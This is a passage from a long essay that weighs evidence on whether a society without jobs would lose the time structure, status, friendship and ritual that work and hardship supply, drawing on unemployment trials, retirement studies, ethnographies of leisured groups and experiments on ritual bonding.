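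In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, Kasy and Lehner asked both groups about Jahoda's latent functions and about money. The table gives each group's scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column shows how often a random reshuffling within the pairs would produce a difference at least as large, so a low figure makes chance an unlikely explanation.

| Benefit | Early group | Later group | Difference | Probability from chance alone |
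|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.3% |

The main result, a gain of 0.11 on an index that averages all six rows, fits Jahoda's theory. But financial strain improved most, accounting for almost a third of the total gain. Participants' monthly income had risen from €888 to €1,280. Without the financial row, the average gain falls to about 0.09. Among the latent functions, only recognition clearly improved. The evidence for a gain in time structure, which the men of Marienthal had so visibly lost, was weak.

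The trial was small, and only 43 people answered these questions. The later group had just begun its training course, so its members also had somewhere to be in the morning. The survey took place during the pandemic, when even people with jobs met fewer others. Kasy and Lehner also estimate that assignment to the early group raised employment by only about half, and that the effect of having a job could therefore be about twice as large.

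A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the index than long-term unemployed people in similar towns. They also rated their social status higher, but did not report significantly more social contacts.

Much of the work was the kind a parish or club might organise. The social enterprise renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. The state had created these jobs largely for the sake of the people who did them, and participants still valued them. That is encouraging for anyone who would like to keep something like employment after the economy stops needing it. But the furniture and gardens did need attention, and people might get less satisfaction from the same tasks if a machine could do them better.

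### Work, income or stigma

Abundance would restore an unemployed person's income and might restore their social standing, so it matters how much of the harm of unemployment comes from losing the work itself.

Lack of money seems to explain some of Kunze and Suppa's results, because people went to fewer concerts and films and did more things that were free. But it doesn't seem to explain everything, since Brand and Burgard report in *Job Displacement and Social Participation* that later economic and psychological decline explained very little of why displaced workers withdrew socially.

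The best direct test is *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), in which Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved their psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. The refugees lived in camps with little else to do, so work may have been worth more to them than it would be to people with more activities and social groups available to them. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can value a job for more than its pay.

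Evidence also suggests that stigma is part of the harm of unemployment. Kunze and Suppa cite a British study by Andrew Clark in which unemployment harmm​ed men's wellbeing less where more of their neighbours were also out of work. In a Swiss study by Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive, it did more harm in places with a stronger work ethic. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (Song, 2018) found that American men who had been laid off rated their lives lower than other men did, while those whose plant had closed did not. A layoff suggests that the employer could have kept the worker but preferred someone else. However, Song found no such difference among women and had no data on how satisfied people were before they lost their jobs.

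Unemployed people may feel better day to day than their low opinion of their lives suggests. In a German study by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, they felt about as good over a day as people with jobs, apparently because they spent more of it on things they enjoyed. This is hard to explain if empty time is the main harm of unemployment, but it makes sense if unemployed people feel they have failed at something society expects of them.

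Stigma does not explain the decline of Marienthal, where so many people were out of work that hardly anyone could look down on a neighbour for it. Poverty or the loss of work itself could explain the decline. Studying a rich community in which nobody had a job would settle the question, but the closest available example is retirement.

### Retirement as a test case

Someone who retires at 65 loses the same latent functions as someone who is laid off. Yet research that Crafts and Stevenson cite suggests that retired people are not miserable, as they should be if those functions were indispensable. Lower-income workers in particular might gain a sense of purpose by retiring. Stevenson suggests this is because workers with scarce skills can bargain for interesting jobs as well as high pay, so a cleaner usually has less meaning to lose than a surgeon.

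A study by Clemens Hetschko and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of stigma. It followed Germans who were unemployed until they reached retirement. Retiring changed very little in their daily lives, since they had no job before or after, but their satisfaction with life rose considerably. As pensioners, they were no longer expected to work. Consistent with this, Brand and Burgard found that people who lost a job between the ages of 53 and 64 did not withdraw from community life. Brand thought they could pass the loss off as early retirement.

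People who retire do not necessarily become active in their community. In 2015 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 23.5 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over had volunteered in the past year, compared with 28 per cent of those aged 45 to 54. But the older volunteers gave a median of 94 hours, compared with 52 for volunteers of all ages. Retirement may mostly allow people who already volunteer to do more of it.

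Attendance at worship is harder to interpret, because today's retired people belong to more religious generations. Churchgoing among older Britons has fallen recently despite their free weekdays. Loneliness is less common among retired people than many people suppose. An Office for National Statistics analysis from 2018 found that adults aged 16 to 24 felt lonely more often than older groups. Old people who are widowed or ill are an exception, but stopping work causes neither widowhood nor illness.

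Retirement also coincides with ageing. Vogelsang (2020), in *Social Participation Across Midlife and Later Life*, followed 6,627 people from the same Wisconsin survey from age 35 to 71. Most gradually withdrew from social activity, mainly by meeting friends less and exercising less in groups. Researchers who compared people only at 60 and 70 could easily attribute to retirement a decline that had begun decades earlier.

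Retired people are more likely to be socially active if they are healthy and were active before. *Psychosocial Working Conditions and Social Participation. A 10-Year Follow-Up of Senior Workers* found that people with high social participation at the start had about eight times the odds of high participation ten years later. Good health and education also predicted high participation. People who leave work because they are ill would probably be less active with or without a job. *Depressive Symptomatology in Early Retirees Associated With Reason for Retirement*, which uses a survey of people in Leipzig, links early retirees' mental health to why they stopped working.

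Today's retired people have had forty years to make friends at work, join a union branch or run a football team, and they can still draw on the habits, contacts and skills they gained. In a society without jobs, people who had never had one would need to acquire these in another way.

### What people say about their jobs

The anthropologist Claudia Strauss has interviewed Americans about what work means to them. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* draws on Strauss's account of people returning to work after the Covid-19 lockdowns. Most were very relieved to go back, although they did not live for their jobs and liked having shorter hours and longer holidays. A woman at a visitor centre in Michigan said she had finished every project in her house and wondered what else there was to do. People liked the company of colleagues and pleasant surroundings, but above all they liked to feel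 competent and respected.

Lockdown is a poor model of leisure because it closed the choirs, churches and cafés where the visitor centre's staff might have spent their time, as well as the centre itself. Some of their relief at returning to work must have come from getting out of the house.

An analysis published in 2025 looked at interviews from the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal programme for unemployed writers that recorded the life stories of thousands of mostly elderly Americans in the late 1930s. According to Collier, the researchers were surprised to find that work contributed as much to the meaning of these lives as family and community did. This was true of men and women and in every region. People were proud of doing a job well, of their skills and of the recognition they received, but few described their work as a calling.

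These people had needed to work, and most had spent the majority of their waking lives doing it, so they would naturally look for meaning there. Their stories show that ordinary jobs can give people a great deal, but not that the same people would have found less in a life without jobs. Stevenson describes a 2024 Japanese government survey that asked people about *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living. It was only weakly related to income, and people who volunteered and took part in their communities reported much more of it. Happier people may be keener to volunteer, but the result at least suggests that a wage is not essential to it.

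### Arendt and the popes on the end of labour

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the philosopher Hannah Arendt warned that automation could lead to "a society of laborers without labor". By labour she meant the endless effort of keeping people alive, such as cooking a meal that is soon eaten. She distinguished it from work, which makes lasting things like tables and poems, and from action, which people undertake together as citizens.

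Arendt ranked labour lowest among human activities, so she had no wish to preserve it for its own sake. She feared that modern people had come to see almost every activity as a way of making a living. Once freed from labour, she thought, they would no longer know the higher activities that make freedom worth having, and would fill their time with consumption. Jahoda's theory suggests that people without jobs need substitutes for them, whereas on Arendt's view they need to recover a sense of what else life could be for.

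The mill workers of Marienthal are hard to reconcile with Arendt's view that labourers have forgotten action. While they had jobs, they ran a political party, argued over newspapers and fought after political meetings, and they gave up much of this only when the work stopped. Only seven of the 37 members of the local Young Socialist Workers were unemployed. Having a job seems to have helped the mill workers take part in civic life, but it is hard to be sure because they also became poor when they lost their jobs.

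Catholic teaching places a high value on work. Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers' right to a decent wage and to form associations. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II argued that the dignity of work comes mainly from the person who does it and only secondarily from what it produces. On that view, a carpenter's work does not lose its dignity when a machine makes better chairs. He also defined work broadly, as any human activity, manual or intellectual, that could count as work. A grandmother who looks after children is working in this sense, so many people could still work in a society without jobs.

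Other parts of the teaching are less compatible with abundance. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis wrote that increasingly replacing human work with technology would harm humanity. He thought that giving money to the poor should be temporary and that the larger aim should be a dignified life through work. A permanent income from the machines' output would put payments ahead of work.

Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution. He said that AI now posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". In a message to a conference on AI the following month, he asked people to judge the technology by its effects on intellectual and spiritual as well as material wellbeing. Machines that ended poverty but left people with nothing to do could fail that test, depending partly on what people could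 belong to besides a workplace.

### Whether these functions could move back

Employers have taken over some of what congregations and clubs used to provide. Church Life Journal's *Migrations of the Holy Into the Workplace* describes workplaces with fitness groups, meditation and book clubs, and a Californian organisation that designs rituals for companies. The sociologist Carolyn Chen drew on more than a hundred interviews in Silicon Valley for *Work Pray Code* (2022). She described religious people who moved there for work and gradually dropped their congregations as their jobs took up their energy and met many of the same needs.

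A defender of the hopeful argument can use this against Jahoda. If people now get their friends and sense of purpose from an office because it drew them away from a church, they might go back to the church once the office closes. The link between jobs and Jahoda's latent functions would then be a feature of industrial society, and other institutions could perform those functions again. A monastery, for example, gives its members a strict timetable, companionship, a common purpose, a recognised status and regular tasks without paying them a salary.

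This is plausible in the long term. Marienthal suggests that it does not happen automatically, since the clubs there shrank when the mill closed, though two years of severe poverty gave them little chance. Another difficulty, according to Church Life Journal, is that work is one of the few forms of social participation that most people cannot avoid. Someone without a job has to choose to join something, whereas a monastery can keep its timetable because its members have promised to follow it.

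In a 2006 study of Americans, Diana Mutz and Jeffery Mondak found that people heard more political views unlike their own at work than in other social settings, including churches and voluntary groups. Few people choose their colleagues, whereas they choose a congregation partly because they agree with it. If people socialized less at work and more in congregations, many might have as many friends as before but meet fewer people who disagreed with them.

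## Status among people who did not need jobs

A job puts people among colleagues they did not choose and lets them win respect from strangers who know nothing about their family. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), Collier treats this respect as the most important thing work provides after money.

Collier believes people can live meaningful lives without jobs, since most people in history never looked to work for meaning. But everyone needs to know where they stand in society and to have their peers' respect. Workers can earn that respect through skill and usefulness, even in ordinary jobs. Collier cites *Working*, Studs Terkel's interviews with people in Chicago in the early 1970s. Farm labourers and advertising executives alike complained that others treated them like robots, and minded the disrespect more than the repetition.

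Collier expects people without jobs to get respect from their relationships and the groups they belong to. Each member's behaviour would then affect the whole group's reputation, so members would have a reason to watch each other, gossip about each other's behaviour and keep out anyone who might embarrass them.

The economist Alex Imas expects human work to survive in a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. Collier thinks such forecasts are probably right but regrets the prospect, because people would get these jobs largely through personal connections.

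### Courtiers, board members and West Enders

Collier's first example is the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. The duc de Saint-Simon, who wrote famous memoirs of it, spent much of his life in disputes about rank, such as whether magistrates could keep their hats on in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and to judge their loyalties from their clothes. The historian Antoine Lilti says that even the later Paris salons, known for philosophy, were mostly places for political gossip.

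Courtiers had practical reasons to behave like this. The king controlled pensions, offices and military commands, and many nobles were in debt. A duke who lost favour could lose a large part of his income. Versailles is therefore better evidence of how people behave when one man controls their income than of how they behave when their income is secure. Collier accepts that centuries of feudal custom shaped the court and that a modern society would start from a better place.

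Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984) describes a gentler version of the same life in an American Midwestern city. Only one of the women had a paid job, and none had grown up expecting to need one. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony and hospitals, where they mostly raised money from other rich people. About a third disliked this work but felt obliged to do it. One spoke of "that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". Many did not want paid staff, or the people the charities served, to have much say in running them. One woman still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into one of the city's oldest families.

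The women Ostrander studied make the hopeful argument seem naive, because they had money, education and time, yet spent much of their time on duties they doubted were useful. A wish for status can still support communal institutions. An orchestra can pay its players with money a hostess raised to keep up her social position, even if she doesn't care much for the music.

The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958 and described its working-class Italian Americans in *The Urban Villagers* (1962). The men had jobs but took no status from them. Their lives revolved around a peer group of relatives and childhood friends, who met in one another's flats most evenings and talked until late. They admired a good talker and distrusted outsiders. Boys might bully a peer who did too well at school. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to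 organise against it, partly because they were suspicious of anyone who tried to lead.

This case counts against Collier in one respect. Gans thought the West Enders' clannishness was mostly a reasonable response to poverty, exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians, and he saw it weakening as their economic conditions improved. If he was right, a secure income should loosen the ties within such groups. Collier also points out a selection effect, since people who wanted office jobs and a house in the suburbs had already left.

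All these examples leave out people who earn respect for unpaid achievements. A chess player's rating depends on results, and a good tenor is welcome in most choirs whoever his parents are. Like a promotion, this respect depends on performance. Collier could reply that it is mostly limited to people who share the activity, since few people outside the chess club know what a rating of 2,100 means, whereas almost everyone knows roughly what a nurse does.

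### Markets and the freedom to choose friends

Collier's fear of a more relational society rests on the historical claim that friendship became freer once people no longer needed friends to survive. Silver (1989) gives the fullest version of this claim in *Friendship and trust as moral ideals*. For much of history, friends openly owed each other protection, money and political support without embarrassment, whereas people today think keeping accounts spoils a friendship. Silver mentions men in the Philippines who explained that they had no friends outside their own community because they had no enemies.

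Silver's explanation draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel. A customer who quarrels with a baker can go to another, but a vassal who quarrelled with his lord might lose his land. Once markets, courts and public offices meet practical needs, people can replace almost anyone they depend on, so they are free to choose friends because they enjoy their company.

Silver supports this with cases where impersonal institutions were missing or out of reach. A French writer of 1676 warned that a royal favourite who looks for a friend in the king "meets his master". In the 1960s the anthropologist Elliot Liebow studied poor black men in Washington whose earnings were low and irregular. They relied on friends for everyday necessities, and some publicly declared themselves brothers. But these friendships often failed in a crisis, when the men most needed help from each other and were least able to give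 it. Silver blames the lack of impersonal institutions more than poverty, because he finds the same mixture of high ideals and distrust among Renaissance aristocrats.

Adam Smith's *Of the Character of Virtue* compares clans with commercial societies. Where the law is weak, relatives live close together for defence. A Highland chief, for example, would treat the poorest man of his clan as a cousin. Families scatter and forget each other within a few generations when the law protects everyone. Smith thought the best friendships come from "natural sympathy" between people who admire each other's character, and contrasted them with attachments formed for convenience.

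Scholars disagree about how warm Smith expected commercial friendship to be. Hill and McCarthy (2004), in *On friendship and neccessitudo in Adam Smith*, argue against Silver that Smith expected it to be cool. Smith's description of the prudent man supports them. The prudent man is a steady friend to a few people, but he rarely goes to lively gatherings because they might interrupt "the steadiness of his industry". A defender of the hopeful argument could use this passage, since a man who no longer needed to be industrious could attend such gatherings. Badhwar (2008), in *Friendship and commercial societies*, is closer to Silver and argues that market societies give friendship a more secure basis than any other developed form of society.

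This dispute matters less to Collier's argument than whether friendship became freer. Silver's evidence on that question is suggestive but mostly literary. He also describes an ideal by which modern people judge their friendships, and they may often fail to live up to it.

### Whether a guaranteed income would preserve this independence

Collier associates the freedom to choose friends with people's ability to support themselves by their own labour. But Smith's account of the clans attributes this freedom to the law, and Silver includes public administration alongside markets. Neither explanation requires people to earn a wage. If an office must pay every citizen the same amount under a fixed rule, nobody has to please a friend, a cousin or a husband to eat. Such a payment could make people more independent than a job does, because an employee still has to please a boss. Some of the Swedish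 women who divorced after winning the lottery may have been using this freedom.

The best reply is that people depend on each other for more than money. Suppose a woman has a secure income but gets all her respect from one circle of friends. If they drop her for marrying a man they disapprove of, she can still pay the rent, but she has lost her standing with everyone whose opinion matters to her. A colleague who thought well of her work would have given her another source of respect. Collier sees this dependence as much like the old material one.

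People whose labour is worth nothing also have less power than workers, who can change employers or go on strike. They depend on the government alone for their payments and can withhold only their votes, so the government can choose to attach conditions to the money.

An unconditional income would probably preserve the independence that Smith and Silver describe. It would not give people respect, but they could avoid depending on one group for it by belonging to several. Someone who sings in a choir, plays in a football team and attends a chapel can fall out with one group and still have the other two. This works only where there are many groups and they admit newcomers easily, which was not true of the West End or of Ostrander's clubs.

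### Why abundance may intensify contests for rank

Adam Smith thought the wish for rank among our equals was "perhaps, the strongest of all our desires". He believed people worked for wealth mainly to satisfy it, because bodily needs are "always very easily supplied". If so, machines that supplied those needs would not remove the stronger motive.

The economist Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why competition for status can get worse when everyone gets richer. He used the term "positional" for goods whose value depends on how they compare with what others have, such as a house with an unspoilt view or a place at a leading university. He likened competing for them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd, where nobody sees any better if everyone does it. As people grow richer, they spend more on these goods, which raises prices or entry requirements.

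Cheap time can have the same effect. Suppose ten people want to chair a town's music festival. The post is worth £10,000 to each of them, and each person's chance of getting it equals their share of the hours that all ten spend courting the committee. With *n* equal rivals, a prize worth *V* and an hour worth *c*, the time each one spends is

hours = *V*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*n*² × *c*)

When the rivals could earn £20 an hour, each spends 45 hours competing. If jobs disappear and an hour is worth only £5 to them, each spends 180 hours and still has a one in ten chance of winning.

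The numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if machines made people's other free time so enjoyable that an hour of it was worth more than before. People can also create more prizes. If the ten split into five pairs, and the two people in each pair compete for an honour worth £2,000, each person spends 100 hours and five of them win. A society with thousands of small clubs might therefore waste less effort on rank than one with a single court, though it would still have few honours that everybody recognised.

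Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that rich people had long used free time itself as a mark of rank, because openly doing no productive work showed that they could afford not to. He called this conspicuous leisure. He repeated a story, almost certainly untrue, about a king who let a fire burn him to death because the servant who moved his chair was away.

Much of a gentleman's leisure took place out of sight, so he needed a way to prove it to others. Veblen thought good manners and a knowledge of dead languages or racehorses could do this, because nobody could acquire them without spending a lot of unproductive time. He allowed that people may have taken them up for other reasons, but believed they lasted as accomplishments because they were useful evidence of leisure.

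In a society without jobs, idleness would not distinguish anyone, since everyone could live without working. Difficult accomplishments would still show talent and persistence, and people might compete harder over them. This competition would have some benefits. A student who starts Greek to impress her friends may come to love Homer, and a choir gains from a soprano's practice whatever her motive. The competition would do harm if people valued an accomplishment only while others lacked it, because they would then have a reason not to teach it.

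### Athens, gentleman scientists and Dutch millionaires

Other leisured people did much better than Saint-Simon. In democratic Athens, citizens governed themselves. Each year 6,000 of them formed the pool of jurors, and 500 were chosen by lot to sit on the council. Rich men competed for honour by paying for warships and festival choruses, which helped fund great drama. The sponsor of a winning chorus might put up a monument to himself.

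Athens depended heavily on slaves, who worked in many homes and workshops and mined the silver that helped pay for the fleet. But most citizens still worked, as farmers, craftsmen or labourers, and the city paid jurors so that poorer men could afford to serve. Athens is therefore good evidence that working people can have a rich public life, but weaker evidence about people without work. Some of its greatest thinkers were not citizens, including Aristotle, a resident foreigner who could not vote.

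Early modern science owed a good deal to men with private incomes. Robert Boyle, whose father was one of the richest men in Ireland, spent his life on experiments. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin never needed a salary either. The historian Steven Shapin argued in *A Social History of Truth* (1994) that a private income helped make a gentleman's reports believable, because other gentlemen assumed he had no reason to lie for money. Shapin also showed that paid assistants, most of whose names are lost, did much of Boyle's laboratory work.

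Boyle was also very unusual. Leisure made his career possible, but most gentlemen with the same advantage did not pursue science. The statistician Gregory King estimated that England had about 16,600 families of gentlemen or higher rank in 1688. The Royal Society elected roughly 550 fellows between 1660 and 1700. Even if every fellow had come from a different one of these families, only about one family in thirty would have produced a fellow in those forty years, and many fellows did little science.

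Research on rich people today avoids the problem of picking famous examples. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, 2019) compared 863 wealthy Dutch people with 1,232 members of the general population. Both groups spent about 46 per cent of their time on leisure. According to Pulse Kenya, the millionaires spent 22 per cent of their time on active leisure, such as socialising, prayer, exercise, hobbies and volunteering, and 24.3 per cent on passive leisure, such as television and rest. The figures for the general population were 15.7 per cent and 30.2 per cent. Over sixteen waking hours, the difference in active leisure is about an hour a day.

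This fits the hopeful argument unusually well, but the millionaires worked as many hours as other people. In a second sample, Smeets and colleagues found that the rich had more control over what they did at work, and PsyPost reports a suggestion that they come home less tired. Energetic people may also be more likely to become rich. The study shows how people with money and good jobs spend their evenings, but not how they would spend whole days without work.

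How people got their money seems to matter too. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) found in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* that millionaires who had earned their fortunes were somewhat happier than those who had inherited them. A citizen living on a share of the machines' output would be more like the heirs. But heirs today live among people who admire success in business, and the comparison with self-made millionaires would fade if nobody could earn a fortune.

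Every leisured elite is an imperfect guide to how a whole population would live without needing jobs, because its members can take pride in belonging to a minority and look down on their servants or tenants. If everyone had the same secure income, that source of pride would disappear. People might then care less about rank, as Keynes hoped when he criticised the idle rich, or they might look for finer distinctions among themselves.

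### Kuwait's evening gatherings

Kuwait's citizens, with their oil-funded benefits and often undemanding government jobs, come closer to being a whole population with a secure income. Redman's ethnographic study *The Diwaniyya* (2014) is about the diwaniya, which is both a reception room and the gathering of men who meet there in the evening. He spent 18 months in Kuwait between 2006 and 2010, visited diwaniyas and formally interviewed 58 people, most of them Kuwaiti men.

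Before oil, only rich merchant families could afford to host diwaniyas regularly. Oil money spread the custom to most households. A study published in 1984 found that 78 per cent of Kuwaitis still went to diwaniyas, though many now had to drive across the city to reach them. A 2005 directory listed 3,522 diwaniyas and missed many more. Officials told Redman that by late 2010 they had demolished about 13,000 diwaniyas built illegally on public land. UNESCO added the diwaniya to its list of intangible heritage in 2025, according to Arab Times' *The Diwaniya* (2026).

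Redman's explanation makes the diwaniya weaker evidence than it first appears that people with secure incomes will take up a communal tradition. Kuwait's bureaucracy is slow and opaque, and people often need a personal contact, known as *wasta*, to obtain a permit, a job or a benefit. Men find these contacts at the diwaniya, and some hosts even kept computer lists of their guests' relatives and where they worked. Kuwaitis have the state's money but still depend on contacts because they lack the impersonal administration that Silver thought free friendship required.

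Redman may overstate the role of contacts. He found his interviewees by word of mouth, and once *wasta* had come up several times, he made a point of asking about it. He also describes men who came to play cards, raise money for charity or see their cousins. Men probably come for both kinds of reasons, but nobody has measured how many would still come if they didn't need contacts to get permits.

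Much of what Redman and others describe fits Collier's account of groups that guard their membership. One man told Redman that people want a diwaniya "simply to say that they have one", and some wealthy families have built huge freestanding halls. In traditional diwaniyas, guests sit in order of age, according to the Asia Research Institute's *Transformation of Diwaniyyas in Post-Covid Kuwait*. Another man said a stranger could walk in but would feel uncomfortable. Marafie (2023) argues that excluding women has kept them out of the networks where men make decisions, although women have begun to hold diwaniyas of their own. AGSI reports that some younger men now choose mixed cafés instead, out of sight of their fathers and uncles.

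Kuwaiti citizens are also an elite in their own country. About two-thirds of the residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and do not share in the citizens' benefits. Since 2024 the government has withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. Athens did something similar in the 440s BCE. Plutarch records that when an Egyptian ruler sent a gift of grain for the citizens, they challenged each other's ancestry in court and struck nearly 5,000 people off the rolls. Historians doubt the number, but the citizens had a clear motive, since each name removed left more grain for the rest. Even if machines did the work that foreigners do in Kuwait, a country that paid its citizens a share of the output would still have to decide who was a citizen.

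## What rituals do and whether they need hardship

Kuwaiti men kept up their evening gatherings after oil made them rich, and people in districts hit by earthquakes became more religious for a time. Both wealth and danger can apparently support communal practices. Whether rituals would survive in a safe and rich society depends on what they do for their participants. Researchers have proposed four main effects, and a single ceremony could have all four.

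| Proposed effect | What people put in | What they are supposed to get | Does it need hardship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared excitement | Attention to the same event in the same place | A feeling of unity | No |
| Moving in time | Singing, marching or dancing together | Warmth and cooperation | No |
| Credible commitment | Pain, money or time | The trust of other members | It needs a cost, which people can choose |
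| Relief from anxiety | A fixed series of actions | A sense of control | It needs something to fear |

### Shared excitement

The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) that people at a gathering turn from their private concerns to the beliefs they share. They make the same gestures and cries, and each person's feeling strengthens everyone else's. Durkheim called the resulting exaltation collective effervescence. He thought any shared emotion could produce it, so a funeral could bind people just as a feast could.

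*Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements* (Pizarro, Zumeta and colleagues, 2022) combined 50 studies covering 182,738 people. Those who felt more of this exaltation also identified more with the group, with a correlation of 0.52 at demonstrations. But most of the research relied on self-reports, and people who already love a group may feel the exaltation more easily.

Heart monitors give a less subjective measure. In the Spanish village of San Pedro Manrique, people walk over hot embers one at a time, so they are not moving in step. UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals* reports that the heart rates of the walkers and their watching friends and relatives rose and fell almost together, but visitors' heart rates did not. The relatives were presumably worried about someone they loved, so the ritual may have revealed their closeness more than it created it.

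In *Social bonding through shared experiences*, Chung, Mennella and colleagues (2024) showed pairs of strangers clips from a comedy, a film about suffering animals and a dull video of a library. Half the pairs had a curtain between them. Strong physical arousal went with mutual liking only in pairs who could see each other, and the two people did not need to feel the same emotion. Technical problems cut the main analysis to 39 pairs, but the result suggests that people can bond over excitement in a comfortable room.

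Football fans' rituals also produce shared arousal without hardship. UConn Today's *It's Not the Game, It's the Group* describes a study in which Brazilian supporters wore heart monitors on the day of a state final. Their shared arousal was higher during the ritual before the match than at any point in the game except a goal. The Guardian's *Are pre-match rituals more exciting than actual football games* (2025) notes that the sample was very small.

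### Moving in time together

Worshippers felt 5.4 per cent closer to their congregations after ordinary services than before them, according to *Religious rituals in the United Kingdom and Brazil* (Charles, van Mulukom and colleagues, 2026). The 265 participants came from 13 English churches and 11 Brazilian groups that practise Umbanda, an Afro-Brazilian religion.

The researchers suspected that singing and dancing release the body's own opioids, which dull pain. To measure pain threshold, they inflated a blood-pressure cuff on each person's arm until it became very uncomfortable. People whose threshold rose more also felt closer to the others, but the rise explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in closeness. The study had no comparison group, so an hour over tea with the same friends might have had the same effect.

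Laboratory experiments do have comparison groups, but they have not replicated well. In a much-cited 2009 study, Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath found that students who had moved in time with one another trusted each other more and cooperated better. *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (Atwood, Schachner and Mehr, 2022) reports that two attempts to repeat one of the 2009 experiments failed when the experimenters did not know who had moved in time. Atwood and colleagues also described another of the experiments, a walk around a campus, to 216 people who had not taken part. These people predicted what the walkers had reported, including more trust but no more happiness. Participants may therefore report the closeness they expect to feel.

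In *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023) reply that 14-month-old babies became more helpful after bouncing in time with someone, and babies are unlikely to know what result the researchers hope for. People also felt closer to figures that moved in time with them in a virtual-reality experiment where neither participants nor experimenters knew the condition.

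The dispute is partly about which outcome matters. Romero-Naranjo (2026) notes in *Beyond unison* that in the nine experiments where the experimenter did not know the condition, moving in time had no detectable effect on how people behaved but still improved how they felt about each other. Singing together probably makes people warmer towards one another, but it is much less certain that they then help each other more.

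Romero-Naranjo suggests that musicians also learn whom they can rely on. If four people each have their own part and one keeps going when a neighbour gets lost, the others will notice, which they may not do if everyone has the same part. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, a difficult piece would help a group more than an easy one.

Dancing in time does not require poverty or danger, but it may depend indirectly on work. *Work together, move together*, a study of 34 pairs, found that people who had first cooperated on a task later moved more in time with each other. If dancing does depend on work in this way, people who share fewer tasks would have less of the rapport that helps them sing and dance together.

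### Pain and credible commitment

At the festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius, Tamil Hindu men pierce their skin with needles, hooks and skewers. They then spend several hours carrying a decorated altar called a kavadi, which can weigh 60 kilograms, to a hilltop temple of the god Murugan. For *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), the anthropologist Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues gave people 200 rupees, about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, and let them anonymously donate as much of it as they liked.

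ScienceNordic's *Extreme rituals enhance social cohesion* reports that the 86 participants had performed the painful ritual, watched it or joined in a communal prayer. According to UConn Today, those who had performed or watched the ritual donated over twice as much as those who had prayed, and people who reported more pain donated more. The onlookers donated the most, so a person does not have to undergo the pain to be affected by the ritual.

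These people had chosen their own rituals, and more generous people may have chosen the harder one. Experiments that assign pain at random avoid this selection effect. In 2014 Brock Bastian and colleagues found that students who had done painful tasks together, such as holding their hands in ice water, cooperated more in an economic game. *Pain as Social Glue*, a replication with 158 Slovak students, found no such effect, and neither did its pilot with 153 Czech students. Pain alone is probably not enough, though a few minutes in a laboratory don't include the god, the relatives or the months of anticipation that can be part of a real ritual.

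Another theory is that enduring pain shows commitment to a group. As in the model of burdensome group rules, a demanding ritual can keep out people who want a group's benefits without contributing. But a freeloader can also endure being pierced with a skewer if the benefits are large enough. Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, suggest that believers also expect benefits a freeloader does not, such as a cure or the god's protection. They asked 369 people to imagine either carrying a kavadi or hiking with a heavy pack. Compared with Christians, Tamils expected carrying the kavadi to hurt less, but to take more time and money and bring larger benefits.

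Let *H* be the value of the group's help, *B* the value of the blessing that only believers expect, and *C* the cost of the ritual. Believers take part and freeloaders stay away if

*H* < *C* < *H* + *B*

Suppose the group's help is worth 8 to everyone and the blessing, *B*, is worth 5 to believers. A ritual with a hardship of 10 deters freeloaders, who gain only 8, but not believers, who gain 13. If a secure income then reduces the value of the group's help to 2, the same ritual deters believers too, because they now gain only 7. A milder ritual with a hardship of 5 would again deter only freeloaders. On this reasoning, security would make rituals less severe without ending them. If nobody expects a blessing, *B* is zero and no level of hardship can separate the two groups, which may be why demanding rules did so little for secular communes. But *B* could also come from a secular source,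 such as a love of the music.

In *Scars for war*, Sosis (2007) compared men's initiation rites across 60 societies and found that the harshest were in the societies that fought most often. Men who go to war together need to know who will stay and fight, and peace would remove that reason for a painful rite.

Within Mauritius, need seems to affect the form of the ritual more than whether people take part. In *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being*, Xygalatas, Khan and colleagues followed 19 men who carried a kavadi and 20 who did not. Those who carried one rated their health higher afterwards and showed no lasting physical harm. Poorer men endured more piercings, and chronically ill men seemed to as well, though only four men were in the high-pain group. PsyPost's *New psychology research sheds light on how social hierarchies influence extreme collective rituals*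 (2022) describes a separate study of 80 participants, in which wealthier people built larger kavadis. Most people spent 3,000 to 5,000 rupees on one, but the most elaborate cost up to 40,000.

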